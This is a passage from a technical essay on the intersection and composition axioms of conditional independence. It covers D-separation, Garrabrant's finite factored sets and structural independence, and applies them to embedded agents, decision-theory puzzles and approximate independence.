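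Without intersection, an algorithm that learns causes from data can miss all of a variable's causes. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection when it finds that the two are independent given some others. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of the chain X → Y → Z, with Y a function of X. The algorithm removes the connection between Y and Z because they are independent given X, and the one between X and Z because they are independent given Y, so Z ends up with no causes. In the running example, each pair of variables is independent given one of the others, so a search that tested every pair given every possible set of the other variables would remove all six connections.

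### Noise, merging and partial graphs

One response is to deny that anything is perfectly deterministic. Real memories do make mistakes, and if every combination of values has some probability, intersection holds. But the border then depends on where the mistakes are. If the memory occasionally miscopies the sensor, the door's boundary is {S}. If the memory is exact and the recorded value of the sensor is occasionally wrong, the sensor drops out and the memory takes its place. The two models can be as close to the original table as we like. *Finding meaningful and workable applied mathematics problems in science* (2023), an essay by an author of the impossibility result, describes an attempt to rescue measures of causal effect in this way by adding small perturbations and shrinking them to zero. Near the problem case the measures "fluctuate violently", so they have no limit to settle on.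 (Whether a small amount of noise helps an agent in practice is a question about approximate independence.)

Another response is to merge variables that determine each other. If the sensor, the memory and the action become a single variable, the door has one boundary. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can hold between groups of variables even if it fails within a group, such as a group of measurements at neighbouring points on a climate grid. For prediction, merging seems only to remove redundant variables.

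Merging works less well for an agent that needs to act on its own parts. After someone writes a 1 into the memory while the sensor reads 0, the merged variable has no value. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) gives a physical example in which the effect of setting a variable depends on how it is set. In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, the water settles at some depth. One can force a different depth by cutting down the side of the tub so that it overflows at that height, or by sealing the tub at that height and making sure it is full. Only the first changes the pressure at the drain. Mooij therefore requires an intervention to specify which equation it replaces as well as which variable it sets. For the agent, that means keeping separate equations for the sensor, the memory and the action, which merging was supposed to avoid.

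Merging also doesn't suit variables that share only part of their information, like the two logs from the previous section. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes how Jan Lemeire and co-authors handle this case. They call two variables information equivalent with respect to a third if knowing either tells you as much about the third as knowing the other. The logs are information equivalent with respect to the door. They added tests to the PC algorithm so that it can recognise such pairs. An older approach removes all the determined variables from the model, which would delete the agent's memory and action, leaving only the door and the sensor.

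A third option is to keep the graph and give up faithfulness. Pearl and colleagues accept this compromise because many distributions have no perfectly matching graph. They require only that every separation in the graph be a true independence and that removing any arrow would make this false. The chain from door to action meets both requirements. An agent that used it would never ignore something relevant, but it would sometimes consult a variable for no benefit, as with the sensor in the influence diagram. This does little harm if somebody supplies the right graph. It does more harm if the agent has to learn the graph from data, because the graph with arrows from the sensor to both the memory and the action also meets the requirements.

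### D-separation and its gap

The remaining repair changes the rule for reading the graph. D-separation, with a capital D, extends d-separation by also treating a path as blocked if the known variables determine a node on it. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl developed it for graphs in which some variables are functions of their parents. Each of these variables has a stronger entry in the list of independences behind the graph, because it is independent of all other variables, including later ones, given its parents. Geiger and Pearl report that the four semigraphoid axioms derive everything that follows from such a list, and that D-separation finds exactly those independences in time proportional to the number of arrows.

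Intersection is not among the four, and D-separation can violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation does not cover their example of the vector and its mean, but this appears to be a mistake. The independence in question is Y ⊥ Z | X, where the vector X determines the mean Y. Y is an end of every path from Y to Z, and Mooij's definition explicitly treats a path as blocked if the known variables determine one of its ends. The definition in Pearl and colleagues' 1989 paper applies to every node on the path, including its ends. D-separation therefore finds this independence. It also finds X ⊥ Z | Y, and it correctly leaves Z connected to X and Y together.

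An older procedure, from *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013), gives the same answer. When the value of a determined variable is not given, the procedure replaces the arrows out of that variable with arrows from its parents. The arrow from the mean to the effect becomes an arrow from the vector to the effect, so the vector separates the mean from the effect.

Mooij proves that D-separation given some variables is the same as ordinary d-separation given those variables and everything they determine. This explains why D-separation can violate intersection. The proof that d-separation obeys intersection requires the known variables to be disjoint from the variables whose independence is being tested. When the vector is known, the mean is in both sets.

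D-separation still misses door ⊥ sensor | memory, because determination in the graph runs only from parents to child. D-separation takes into account that the sensor determines the memory. The memory also determines the sensor, since it is an exact copy, but the graph records only that the memory is some function of the sensor's reading. The graph alone doesn't justify the independence, because the same graph would apply if the sensor had ten readings and the memory stored only whether the reading was above five. The sensor would then give information about the door that the memory didn't.

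The same happens when several variables determine one another jointly. D-separation uses the fact that the door's state and the error bit determine the reading, but not that the door's state and the reading determine the error bit. Suppose an error tends to warm the sensor's chip. Someone who knows the door's state and the reading already knows whether there was an error, so the chip's temperature adds nothing about it. D-separation still treats the error and the temperature as dependent given the door's state and the reading, because the graph has an arrow from the error to the temperature and the rule for determination doesn't apply to the error bit, which has no parents.

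*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) reports that an earlier draft used D-separation to handle deterministic relations between experimental conditions. The published method does not rely on D-separation, because it misses some of the independences that a graph and its deterministic relations produce together. An agent that knows its memory is exact could add that fact to the graph by hand, and do the same for every other function it can invert. Garrabrant and colleagues instead replace the graph with a factored space, in which the functions themselves determine the independences.

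## Can a theory drop intersection and keep the other axioms?

A theory can drop intersection and keep the other axioms, and the most developed theory of this kind, finite factored sets, also keeps composition. Garrabrant introduced it in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) because he thought Pearl's method for inferring causes from data relied too heavily on a given list of variables. That list can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible worlds and a probability distribution over them, and to treat everything definable on those worlds as a variable. Many of these variables are functions of one another, and in general no graph matches their independences, so he used products of sets instead. Garrabrant and colleagues later restated the theory in terms of random variables, as factored space models.

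### Factors and histories

In a factored space, every possible world consists of one value for each of several factors, and every combination of values is a world. The agent with the door sensor can be modeled with two factors, the door and the sensor's error bit, which give four worlds. Any function of the world is a variable, whether or not it is a factor. The reading, the memory and the action are always equal, so they are the same function of the world and therefore the same variable.

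The factors represent separate sources of randomness, so the theory considers only distributions in which they are independent, called factorizing distributions. Choosing the factors therefore means assuming which variables are independent. One could also describe the four worlds by the door and the reading, by the reading and the error bit, or by a single factor with four values. But the reading depends on the door, so a space with those two as its factors couldn't represent this agent. The number of possible factorizations grows quickly with the number of worlds, and Garrabrant counts 1,681 for a set of eight.

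The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. The door's history is {door}, and the reading's history is {door, error}.

There is always a smallest set of factors that determines X, because if two sets J and K each determine X, so do the factors they share. To see this, take two worlds that agree on the shared factors, and build a hybrid with the first world's values for the factors in J and the second world's values for the rest. The hybrid agrees with the first world on J and with the second on K, so X has the same value in all three worlds.

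This argument can fail once the agent has some evidence, because a hybrid of two worlds that fit the evidence may not fit it. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of two coins known to have landed the same way. The remaining worlds are heads-heads and tails-tails, and no hybrid of the two fits the evidence. Either coin alone determines how the first coin landed, so there is no smallest set. And if we gave each coin only its own factor as its history, the histories would be disjoint, even though anyone who sees one coin knows how the other landed.

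The definition therefore has a second condition. The history of X given an event C, written H(X | C), is the smallest set of factors J such that

- within C, the factors in J determine X, and
- taking the factors in J from one world in C and the remaining factors from another always gives a world in C.

The second condition means that C may restrict the factors in J and the factors outside J, but doesn't link the two groups. Given that the coins match, only the empty set and the set of both coins meet this condition, so each coin's history contains both coins.

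X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z, the sets H(X | z) and H(Y | z) share no factor.

### An exact memory in a factored space

Suppose the agent's memory contains a 1. Either the door is open and there was no error, or it is closed and there was one. This links the door and the error bit in the same way as the report about the coins links the coins. The histories are:

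| What is known | Door | Sensor | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {door} | {door, error} | {door, error} |
| The memory | {door, error} | empty | empty |
| The sensor | {door, error} | empty | empty |

Given the memory, the sensor's reading is constant, so the sensor's history is empty. An empty set shares no factor with any other, so door ⊥ sensor | memory holds, and so does door ⊥ memory | sensor. These are the two premises of intersection, but its conclusion is false because the door's factor is also in the history of the sensor and the memory.

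All three answers are correct, including the first, which D-separation misses. The factored space also gives the other independence that D-separation misses, between the error and the chip's temperature given the door and the reading. The door and the reading together determine the error bit, so its history given them is empty.

X has an empty history given Y exactly when Y determines X, which Garrabrant writes as X ⊥ X | Y. His axioms have no disjointness condition, so they cover such statements. The determination axiom that van der Gaag and Meyer had to add holds automatically here, because an empty history is disjoint from every history.

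### Five axioms from histories

Symmetry is immediate, because it doesn't matter in which order we compare two histories. Decomposition and composition both follow from one rule:

H((X,Y) | C) = H(X | C) ∪ H(Y | C)

Any set of factors that meets the two conditions for the pair also meets them for each variable, so the left side contains the right. Conversely, the union of the two histories determines both variables. It also meets the second condition, because one can build the required hybrid by exchanging the factors in one history and then those in the other, without leaving C.

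The history of X is disjoint from a union exactly when it is disjoint from both parts. Hence

X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W if and only if X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ Z | W

Read from left to right, this is decomposition, and from right to left it is composition.

Weak union and contraction take more work, because the evidence changes between premise and conclusion. Garrabrant proves two facts about this:

1. If X and Z have disjoint histories given w, then learning Z leaves X's history as it was: H(X | z,w) = H(X | w).
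2. The history of (Y,Z) given w consists of the history of Z given w and all the histories that Y can have once Z is known as well.

For weak union, suppose X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. By the first fact, learning Z doesn't change X's history. By the second, Y's history after learning Z is part of the history of (Y,Z), which is disjoint from X's. So X ⊥ Y | Z,W. For contraction, suppose X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ Y | Z,W. Then X's history is disjoint from Z's history, and after learning Z it is also disjoint from Y's. Learning Z doesn't change X's history, so X's history is disjoint from everything that the second fact puts in the history of (Y,Z). So X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W.

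Garrabrant and colleagues compare the result with the two older relations:

| Axiom | Statistical independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | no | yes | no |
| Composition | no | yes | yes |

### Independence in every factorizing distribution

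The theory's main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every factorizing distribution.

The easy half is showing that X and Y are independent given z if their histories given z are disjoint. In that case, z doesn't link the factors in X's history to the other factors, so the two groups remain independent. X depends only on the first group and Y only on the second.

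For the other half, Garrabrant turns events into polynomials. If d₁ and d₀ are the probabilities that the door is open and closed, and e₁ and e₀ are the probabilities of an error and no error, then the event that the memory contains a 1 has the polynomial d₁e₀ + d₀e₁. This polynomial does not factor into simpler ones, and that failure to factor is the algebraic counterpart of the link between the door and the error bit. The event that the door is open has the polynomial d₁(e₀ + e₁), which is a product, and it creates no such link.

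Now suppose that X and Y are independent given z in every factorizing distribution. Then the polynomial for z must divide the product of the polynomials for (x,z) and (y,z), for every x and y. Polynomials have something like prime factors, and each prime factor of the polynomial for z must divide one of the two. If a prime factor failed to divide the polynomial for some (x,z) and the polynomial for some (y,z), it could not divide their product. So each prime factor divides the polynomials for all values of X or for all values of Y. The factors of the space that it involves are then absent from X's history in the first case and from Y's in the second, so the two histories are disjoint.

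The theorem allows coincidences, in which X and Y are independent in some distributions without being structurally independent. Mayer (2024) proves in *A Theory of Structural Independence* that these are rare, in the sense that the distributions with such a coincidence form a nowhere dense set, so an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can always destroy it. An agent that finds an exact independence in its data therefore has some reason to treat it as structural, although exactly balanced probabilities, such as those of fair coins, can mislead it.

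### The smallest thing to watch

Without intersection, a variable can have several Markov boundaries. The door has three, {S}, {M} and {A}, but in a factored space these are a single boundary because S, M and A are the same function of the world. The two logs from the earlier example are a harder case because they are different variables with different histories.

Uniqueness still holds, in a different form, if the agent can use any function of its variables. The double Markov property holds in every distribution, and the theorem carries it over to structural independence. Suppose two functions of the agent's other variables, Y and Z, are both sufficient summaries, meaning that each makes all those variables irrelevant to a target. Then each makes the other irrelevant, so the target is independent of both given their common part, C. Weak union and contraction extend this independence from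 Y and Z to all the other variables, so C is also sufficient. Since any two sufficient summaries have a sufficient common part, a finite space has a unique coarsest one.

For the two logs, the coarsest summary is the reading that both contain. So an agent allowed to define new variables still has a single smallest variable to watch. But this summary can combine information from several places and may have copies in several others, so it doesn't determine the agent's boundary.

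### Writing to the memory

The four-world space has the same drawback as merging the sensor and the memory, since it cannot represent somebody writing a 1 into the memory while the sensor reads 0.

Adding a factor can fix this. One of Garrabrant's examples contains a factor with three values that would suit a memory: store 0, store 1, or copy the reading. The memory's history is then {door, error, storage}. A 1 in the memory may now be unrelated to the reading, so someone who knows the memory can still learn about the door from the sensor. The first premise of intersection is therefore false, as it was for causal irrelevance. Once we know that the storage factor is "copy", the sensor is again irrelevant given the memory. A single model can thus cover both the undisturbed agent and one that somebody has tampered with.

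Causal graphs allow for much more. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any graph into a factored space. For each variable and each combination of its parents' values, one factor specifies what the variable would be. The chain from door to action needs seven factors and 128 worlds, while the exact model needs two factors and four worlds. Structural independence among the graph's variables then coincides with d-separation, so intersection holds for disjoint sets of those variables.

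Intersection holds there because the graph leaves open how each variable depends on its parents, and most of those 128 worlds have a memory that doesn't always copy the sensor. Intersection may fail if a modeller specifies the functions.

### Which variable came first

Histories also give an order in time. X is before Y if H(X) is contained in H(Y), and strictly before Y if Y's history has at least one further factor. Equivalently, X is before Y when everything independent of Y is also independent of X. In a causal graph, one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other.

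An agent can sometimes work out this order from its records. Suppose the door is open 30% of the time, and the agent has recorded the door's states and the sensor's readings. The sensor is wrong 10% of the time whether the door is open or closed, so its errors are independent of the door's state. They are not independent of the reading, because 21% of "open" readings are wrong but only 5% of "closed" ones are.

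An argument of Garrabrant's shows from the first of these facts alone that the door comes first. The reading and the error bit together determine the door, so the door's history is contained in their combined history. The door's history shares nothing with the error bit's, so it must lie entirely within the reading's. By the same reasoning, the error bit's history also lies within the reading's. The reading's history therefore has at least one factor that the door's lacks, so the door is strictly before the reading.

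A method that used only the door and the reading couldn't have found this, because an arrow in either direction implies the same d-separations. The inference requires the error bit, which wasn't on the original list, and the error bit's independence from the door must be structural. If the door were open exactly half the time, the error bit would happen to be independent of the reading too, and the same argument would put the reading before the door.

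If its memory is slightly unreliable, the agent can infer the whole sequence of door, reading and memory. Garrabrant's example of this type has three bits, and therefore eight observable outcomes, but the model he gives for it has twelve worlds. The general problem is to decide whether a given order follows from a given list of independences and dependences, and it is hard because models can contain structure that the agent doesn't observe. Checking every model up to a certain size settles the question only if larger models never change the answer. Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always decide it.

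The same definition might resolve an apparent loop in how agents make decisions. An agent chooses an act by considering its effects, so the effects can seem to come both before and after the choice. Garrabrant suggests treating the agent's model of the effects as a coarser version of the effects. A coarse variable can be strictly before a finer one, so the model can come before the decision and the decision before the effects.

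Histories given some evidence are harder to interpret, as Mayer also remarks. Without evidence, the door is strictly before the sensor's reading. Given the memory, the reading's history is empty and the door's is {door, error}, so by the same definition the reading is strictly before the door. Garrabrant thinks this conditional order might help when time seems to run in different directions at different levels of description, but he isn't sure it has any philosophical meaning.

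### When an agent observes something

Since an embedded agent has no fixed input channel, Garrabrant defines observation by structural independence. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and the outcome everything in the world that the agent cares about. The agent observes E if

1. A is independent of whether E happens, and
2. A is independent of the outcome given that E does not happen.

An agent in this position can safely choose as if E were true, because its choice doesn't affect whether E is true, and if E is false, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about.

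We can apply this to the agent with the sensor by adding two factors for its choice, one for what it does after a reading of 0 and one for after a reading of 1. Let the outcome consist of the door's state and the agent's act. The choice of what to do after a 1 meets both conditions for the event that the reading is 1, because it is independent of the reading and has no effect if the reading is 0.

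But the same choice does not observe the event that the door is open. If the door is closed, an error can still produce a reading of 1, and then the choice affects the outcome. An agent with a noisy sensor therefore observes its reading but not the door. It observes the reading as a whole because its choice splits into two parts that each observe one value. Garrabrant uses this kind of split to define observing a variable.

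Each condition fails in a well-known problem from decision theory. In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it expects that the agent would see the money and still leave behind a smaller sum in a second box. An agent in front of a full box seems to observe that it is full, but the contents depend on the agent's choice, which violates the first condition. An agent that treated the full box as a fixed fact would take both sums, so the predictor would have left the box empty.

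Causal irrelevance would give the opposite result for the first condition. The predictor has filled the box or left it empty by the time the agent acts, so forcing the agent's choice doesn't change the box's contents. Under the structural relation, the prediction and the act are dependent because both draw on the same factor, the agent's disposition to choose.

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a fair coin lands tails and a predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it expected the agent to pay after tails. The first condition holds because the choice doesn't affect the coin, but the second fails because the choice affects the outcome even when the coin lands heads. An agent that treated tails as an ordinary observation would refuse to pay, and so would miss the $10,000 after heads.

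### When a counterfactual has an answer

The hybrid worlds that explain histories can also represent counterfactuals. To ask what would have happened if the door had been open, we change only the door and keep all the other factors of the actual world, which gives exactly one world.

It is less clear how to answer "What if the reading had been 1?" when it was 0. The reading could have been 1 because the door was open or because there was an error, and these are different worlds. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value fixes every factor in its history, which is true of the door but not of the reading.

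He also gives a weaker condition, which is enough if the agent cares only about some outcome. X is counterfactable relative to the outcome if, once X is known, the factors in X's history are irrelevant to the outcome. It then doesn't matter which of the possible worlds we choose. So we can answer "What would the agent have done if the reading had been 1?", because the reading determines the action, but not "Would the door have been open?" An intervention on the sensor would leave the door as it was, though expressing this requires adding a factor for somebody overwriting the reading, like the storage factor for the memory.

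The weaker condition would be almost useless in a theory with intersection. The temperature of a gas does not determine the energies of its particles, so the temperature isn't counterfactable. If the energies add nothing about a thermometer's reading once the temperature is known, the temperature is counterfactable relative to that reading, and one can sensibly ask what the thermometer would have shown at a higher temperature. But intersection would then make the reading independent of the gas. A variable's history always determines it, so with intersection any variable X would meet the weaker condition only for outcomes to which X is irrelevant.

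### Infinitely many factors

The original theory covers only finite sets of worlds. This excludes an agent that tosses coins forever or any agent in continuous time. The order given by histories would otherwise suit continuous time well, because it doesn't require each variable to have an immediate predecessor.

Garrabrant gives an example of why he doesn't expect the main theorem to carry over to every infinite case. The factors are infinitely many coins, X is whether they all land heads, and Y is whether they all land tails. Both variables depend on every coin, so it seems their histories should overlap. But in any factorizing distribution, at least one of the two events has probability zero, so X and Y are statistically independent.

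One response is to restrict the variables. *Countably Factored Spaces* allows a countable infinity of factors if the worlds form a compact metric space (a space with a well-behaved notion of distance), and admits only variables that fit this notion. This excludes the variable for whether all the coins land heads, because some coin lands tails in worlds arbitrarily close to the all-heads world. Histories, the order in time and the axioms then carry over, but the paper proves only one half of the main theorem, namely that structural independence implies statistical independence. Daniel Filan separately extended all the results, including both halves of the theorem, to countable sets of worlds, which can have only finitely many factors.

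Mayer proves both halves for any number of factors. He starts from a reference distribution and considers only distributions with the same probability-zero events. In the coin example, at least one of X and Y is then constant with probability one, so its history is empty and X and Y are structurally independent.

The drawback is that histories now depend on the reference distribution. Mayer constructs a case in which no single definition of the history is correct for every distribution. An agent that uses this theory has to decide beforehand which events have probability zero, and it should not include acts that it merely expects not to take.

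## Should composition be required?

Composition fails when two variables carry information about a third only in combination. In the standard example, X and Y are independent fair bits, and Z is their exclusive or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This leaves four possible worlds, each with a probability of 1/4:

| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

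Someone who learns Y alone still gives X = 1 a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who learns Z alone. Composition would then make X independent of Y and Z together. But the two together determine X, which is 1 exactly when they differ. The chain rule shows where the inference goes wrong:

I(X; Y,Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

The premises of composition make I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) zero, but they do not limit I(X;Y|Z), the information Y adds about X once Z is known.

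An agent can have good reason to hold beliefs that violate composition, so a theory shouldn't require an agent's beliefs to satisfy it. Structural independence satisfies composition anyway, but it is difficult to work out which of the independences an agent finds are structural.

### Checking one channel at a time

Composition would let an agent examine possible influences separately. Suppose the agent wants to check whether its plan is leaking, and two wires leave the room. The first carries random bits. The second carries the exclusive or of those bits and the plan, which is how a one-time pad encrypts a message. (Garrabrant and colleagues use a message and a random string as their example.) If the agent tests each wire alone, it will correctly find that neither carries any information about the plan, but someone who taps both wires can read the whole plan.

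Testing the wires in pairs isn't safe either. One can spread a plan over 20 wires by sending random bits along 19 of them and the exclusive or of the plan and all those bits along the last. The plan can then be recovered from all 20 wires together, but any 19 reveal nothing about it. By decomposition, a single test of all the wires together would be enough, but they can carry more than a million combinations of bits at any moment, and the agent would need data on all of them.

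Composition can fail even without a spy. In the running example, the sensor's error bit is independent of the door. It is also independent of the reading, because the door is open exactly half the time. But the door and the reading together determine the error bit, so they provide 0.47 bits of information about it. An agent that looked for the causes of its sensor's errors by considering the door and the reading separately would find no dependence on either.

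When composition holds, it can save a lot of work. Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying the Relevant Nodes Without Learning the Model*, wanted to answer any question about a few genes involved in atherosclerosis, given the state of any others, but they had thousands of genes, too many to model. Their method starts with the target genes, adds every gene that is statistically dependent on one of them, then every gene dependent on one of those, and so on. It only tests two genes at a time. They prove that it finds exactly the relevant genes if every combination of values has positive probability and the distribution obeys composition and another axiom, weak transitivity. An exclusive or with a little noise meets all these conditions except composition. With X as the target, the search stops at once and finds neither Y nor Z.

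Any distribution faithful to a graph satisfies composition, and Peña and colleagues argue that their assumptions are not too restrictive. But composition can hold before an agent makes an observation and fail afterwards. Suppose fair coins decide the positions of two switches and a selector. When the selector is in its first position, a lamp lights if both switches are on. When it is in its second position, the lamp lights if exactly one switch is on. The independences among these four variables match a graph with arrows from the switches and the selector to the lamp, so composition holds. Once the agent sees that the selector is in its second position, the lamp is the exclusive or of the switches, and composition fails. To extend their method to a known context, Peña and colleagues assume that every value of the context gives the same independences.

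### Where composition holds

D-separation satisfies composition because any path to a set of variables is a path to one of its members. If no path from X to Y or from X to Z is active given W, then no path from X to {Y, Z} is active given W. The exclusive or is not a counterexample, because its graph is X → Z ← Y and the arrow from X to Z makes one of the premises false.

Structural independence satisfies composition because the history of a pair combines the sources of randomness in the two histories. In the exclusive or example, Z draws on the source of X, so the premise that X and Z are independent is again false.

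Jointly normal variables satisfy composition for a different reason. Covariances, which relate two variables at a time, completely describe the dependence between jointly normal variables, so if X has zero covariance with Y and with Z, it is independent of the pair. Boege notes that this is true even if some variables are exact linear functions of others, in which case intersection can fail. But composition can fail if the variables are each normal but not jointly normal. Let X, Y and V be independent normal variables with mean zero, and let Z have the absolute value of V and the sign of XY. Any two of X, Y and Z are independent, but the signs of Y and Z together determine the sign of X.

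### Noise and loops

Strict positivity, the condition usually assumed to ensure intersection, does not ensure composition. Suppose X and Y are independent fair bits and Z equals their exclusive or 90% of the time. All eight combinations of values are then possible, and X is independent of Y and of Z separately, but Y and Z together give 0.53 bits of information about X.

Boege gives an example in which the violation can be as small as we like. All eight combinations of X, Y and Z start with probability 1/8. Then, only for X = 1, the two combinations in which Y and Z match each lose a small probability ε, and the two in which they differ each gain ε. Y and Z together now give about 11.5ε² bits of information about X. A condition that only requires enough combinations to be possible cannot exclude such cases.

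Suppose a graph joins a value of Y to a value of Z whenever the two can occur together. This graph determines whether any X can violate intersection. Boege asks which Y and Z allow some X to violate composition. Such an X exists exactly when the same graph contains a cycle.

To see this, suppose there is a loop. We can go round it, alternately raising and lowering the probabilities of its lines by the same small amount. Each value on the loop gains as much as it loses, so the probabilities of Y alone and of Z alone stay the same. Let a fair coin X decide whether we begin by raising or by lowering. Then X is independent of Y and of Z but not of the pair. If there is no loop, the probabilities of Y alone and of Z alone fix the probability of every line, because we can work them out one at a time, starting with the values that have only one line. Learning X then cannot change the joint probabilities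 without changing those of Y or Z.

If two bits both vary and all four combinations are possible, the graph has a loop, so some X violates composition, and it is connected, so no X violates intersection. If one bit is an exact copy of the other, like the agent's memory of its sensor, some X violates intersection and none violates composition. For two such bits, both axioms hold for every X only when exactly three combinations are possible, as with a fire and an alarm that sometimes fails but never sounds without a fire.

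Boege also describes a formal duality between the axioms. A statement that two single variables are independent given some of the others becomes a statement that they are independent given the rest. This swaps intersection and composition. Over four discrete variables, 5,736 patterns of independence satisfy intersection, and the same number satisfy composition. The duality doesn't explain the match, since it can turn a pattern that some distribution has into one that none has. Boege believes the match is a coincidence due to the small number of variables.

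Several conditions guarantee composition for a particular X, Y and Z. One is that Y and Z are independent given X, as when X is their common cause. Another is that learning Z first does not increase the information Y gives about X. This holds, for instance, when two parties with private data exchange messages, each of which depends only on the sender's data and the earlier messages. If X and Y are the two parties' data and Z is the next message, composition holds given the conversation so far. A strong form of positive association among the variables also suffices, because learning more then never destroys an independence. Boege gives new conditions that involve a fourth variable and are dual to his conditions for intersection.

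One condition in his survey requires that for any value of Y and any value of Z, at most one value of X can occur with both. This is less useful than it looks, because if X is independent of Y and of Z, every value of X can occur with every value of Y and with every value of Z, so the condition holds only when X is constant.

### Four equally likely possibilities

Composition is a theorem in Garrabrant's theory of factored sets, but he regards it as an obstacle to the theory of logical causality he would like to have. Such a theory would specify which mathematical facts depend on which others, and could help an embedded agent reason about its choices. The agent's choice is a fact about what a certain program outputs, and the same fact determines what a copy of the agent will do, or what a predictor that runs the program will predict.

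The probabilities for such a theory could come from logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016 to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Causal graphs are unsuitable because so many mathematical statements determine one another. Factored sets can handle these dependencies, but they can't handle a uniform distribution on four possibilities. Garrabrant expects such distributions to appear often in logical induction, at least approximately.

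For example, take two distant digits of π that the agent cannot compute. It should give each a 50% chance of being even and treat them as independent, so there are four equally likely cases. The statement that exactly one of the digits is even has probability 1/2 and is independent of each digit's parity, so the three statements form an exclusive or. The agent can't avoid the third statement by choosing its variables carefully, because every function of the possibilities is a variable in the theory. Boege shows that sums with wraparound generalise the exclusive or, so two random digits and the last digit of their sum are also pairwise independent. Composition is then wrong by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

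No factored space can make all three independences structural, however many hidden factors it has. By composition, X would be independent of Y and Z together. Since Y and Z determine X, X would also be independent of itself, and therefore constant. Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* shows that any two of X, Y and Z can serve as the factors of the four worlds. The uniform distribution fits each choice equally well, so it gives the agent no reason to treat one variable rather than another as derived.

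In *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), Garrabrant suggests treating every independence in the data as structural and checking whether this leads to a contradiction. Here it does, so no model fits the recorded independences. His method infers that one variable is before another if this is true in every model that fits, and when there are none, that condition is trivially true of any two variables. An agent that applied the method mechanically would conclude that X is strictly before Y and Y strictly before X.

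### Is the independence an accident?

A defender of composition can reply that X and Z are independent only because Y is exactly fair. If Y is 0 with probability 0.51, then X and Z match 51% of the time, and

I(X;Z) = 1 + 0.51 log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.0003 bits

A slight bias in Y creates a tiny dependence between X and Z. This makes a premise of composition false, so the axiom no longer gives a wrong answer. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the reply with a 51% coin, but they bias X instead of Y, which leaves X and Z independent. If X is 0 with probability 0.51 and Y is fair, Z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is.

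The reply is correct about structure, but it is little help to an agent that has to infer the structure. The agent needs about 10,000 observations to distinguish 51% from 50% by two standard errors. Intervening would be much faster, since changing X while holding Y fixed always changes Z, however biased Y is, but nobody can change a digit of π.

People also make some probabilities exact on purpose. The makers of a one-time pad ensure that its bits are fair, which makes the encrypted message independent of the original, however predictable the original was. Mayer showed that coincidental independences are rare among all factorizing distributions, but not that they are rare among the distributions that people build or agents believe.

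Beliefs are the hardest case for the reply. In the interview, Garrabrant grants that his framework and Pearl's treat a probability of exactly 1/2 or 1/4 as a special coincidence. A Bayesian, however, may arrive at such a value by the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to cases one has no reason to distinguish. Filan worries that a theory that excludes special values might exclude every probability a computer can output, since there are only countably many. That seems too strong for any one model, because a computer can output 0.51, which breaks the coincidence in this example. But symmetry can also produce exact halves from other numbers. If someone tosses the same biased coin twice and the results differ, the probability that heads came first is exactly 1/2.

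Garrabrant sketches a possible repair that adds symmetries to a factored set, such as swapping two factors or the two values of a bit. Suppose the model allows only distributions that the swaps leave unchanged, and one swap exchanges the values of Y. Then Y must be fair, and X is independent of Y and of Z in every allowed distribution, but not of Y and Z together. If structural independence still means independence in every allowed distribution, it no longer obeys composition.

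Alternatively, one could keep composition and stop treating exact independences in an agent's beliefs as evidence of structure. But Garrabrant's method infers the order of variables from these independences, so logical causality would need other evidence of which statements are basic and which are derived.

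## Do the axioms survive when independence is only approximate?

An agent that estimates probabilities from its records almost never estimates exactly zero mutual information between two variables, because any finite sample contains chance correlations. It therefore has to ignore Y whenever I(X;Y|Z) is at most some small ε. An axiom helps such an agent only if small errors in the premises guarantee a small error in the conclusion.

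### Adding up the errors

The chain rule, which gives the exact semigraphoid axioms, also gives their approximate versions:

I(X; Y,Z | W) = I(X; Z | W) + I(X; Y | Z,W)

If Y and Z together give at most ε bits about X, neither term on the right can exceed ε, so decomposition and weak union keep the error at most ε. If the two terms are at most ε₁ and ε₂, the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂, so the error bounds add under contraction. Intersection and composition have no bound of this kind, as the examples below show.

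| Axiom | Errors in the premises | Error in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | ε | ε |
| Decomposition | ε | at most ε |
| Weak union | ε | at most ε |
| Contraction | ε₁ and ε₂ | at most ε₁ + ε₂ |
| Intersection | ε₁ and ε₂ | can stay large as ε₁ and ε₂ shrink |
| Composition | ε₁ and ε₂ | can stay large as ε₁ and ε₂ shrink |

The earlier derivation of door ⊥ action | sensor from two local facts used contraction once. If those facts had errors of 0.01 and 0.02 bits, the door and the action would share at most 0.03 bits given the sensor. In a graph of any size, the error in any independence that d-separation finds is at most the sum of the errors in the local facts. But if a thousand local facts each have an error of 0.001 bits, this bound is one bit, which is useless for a yes-or-no variable because it can't share more than one bit anyway.

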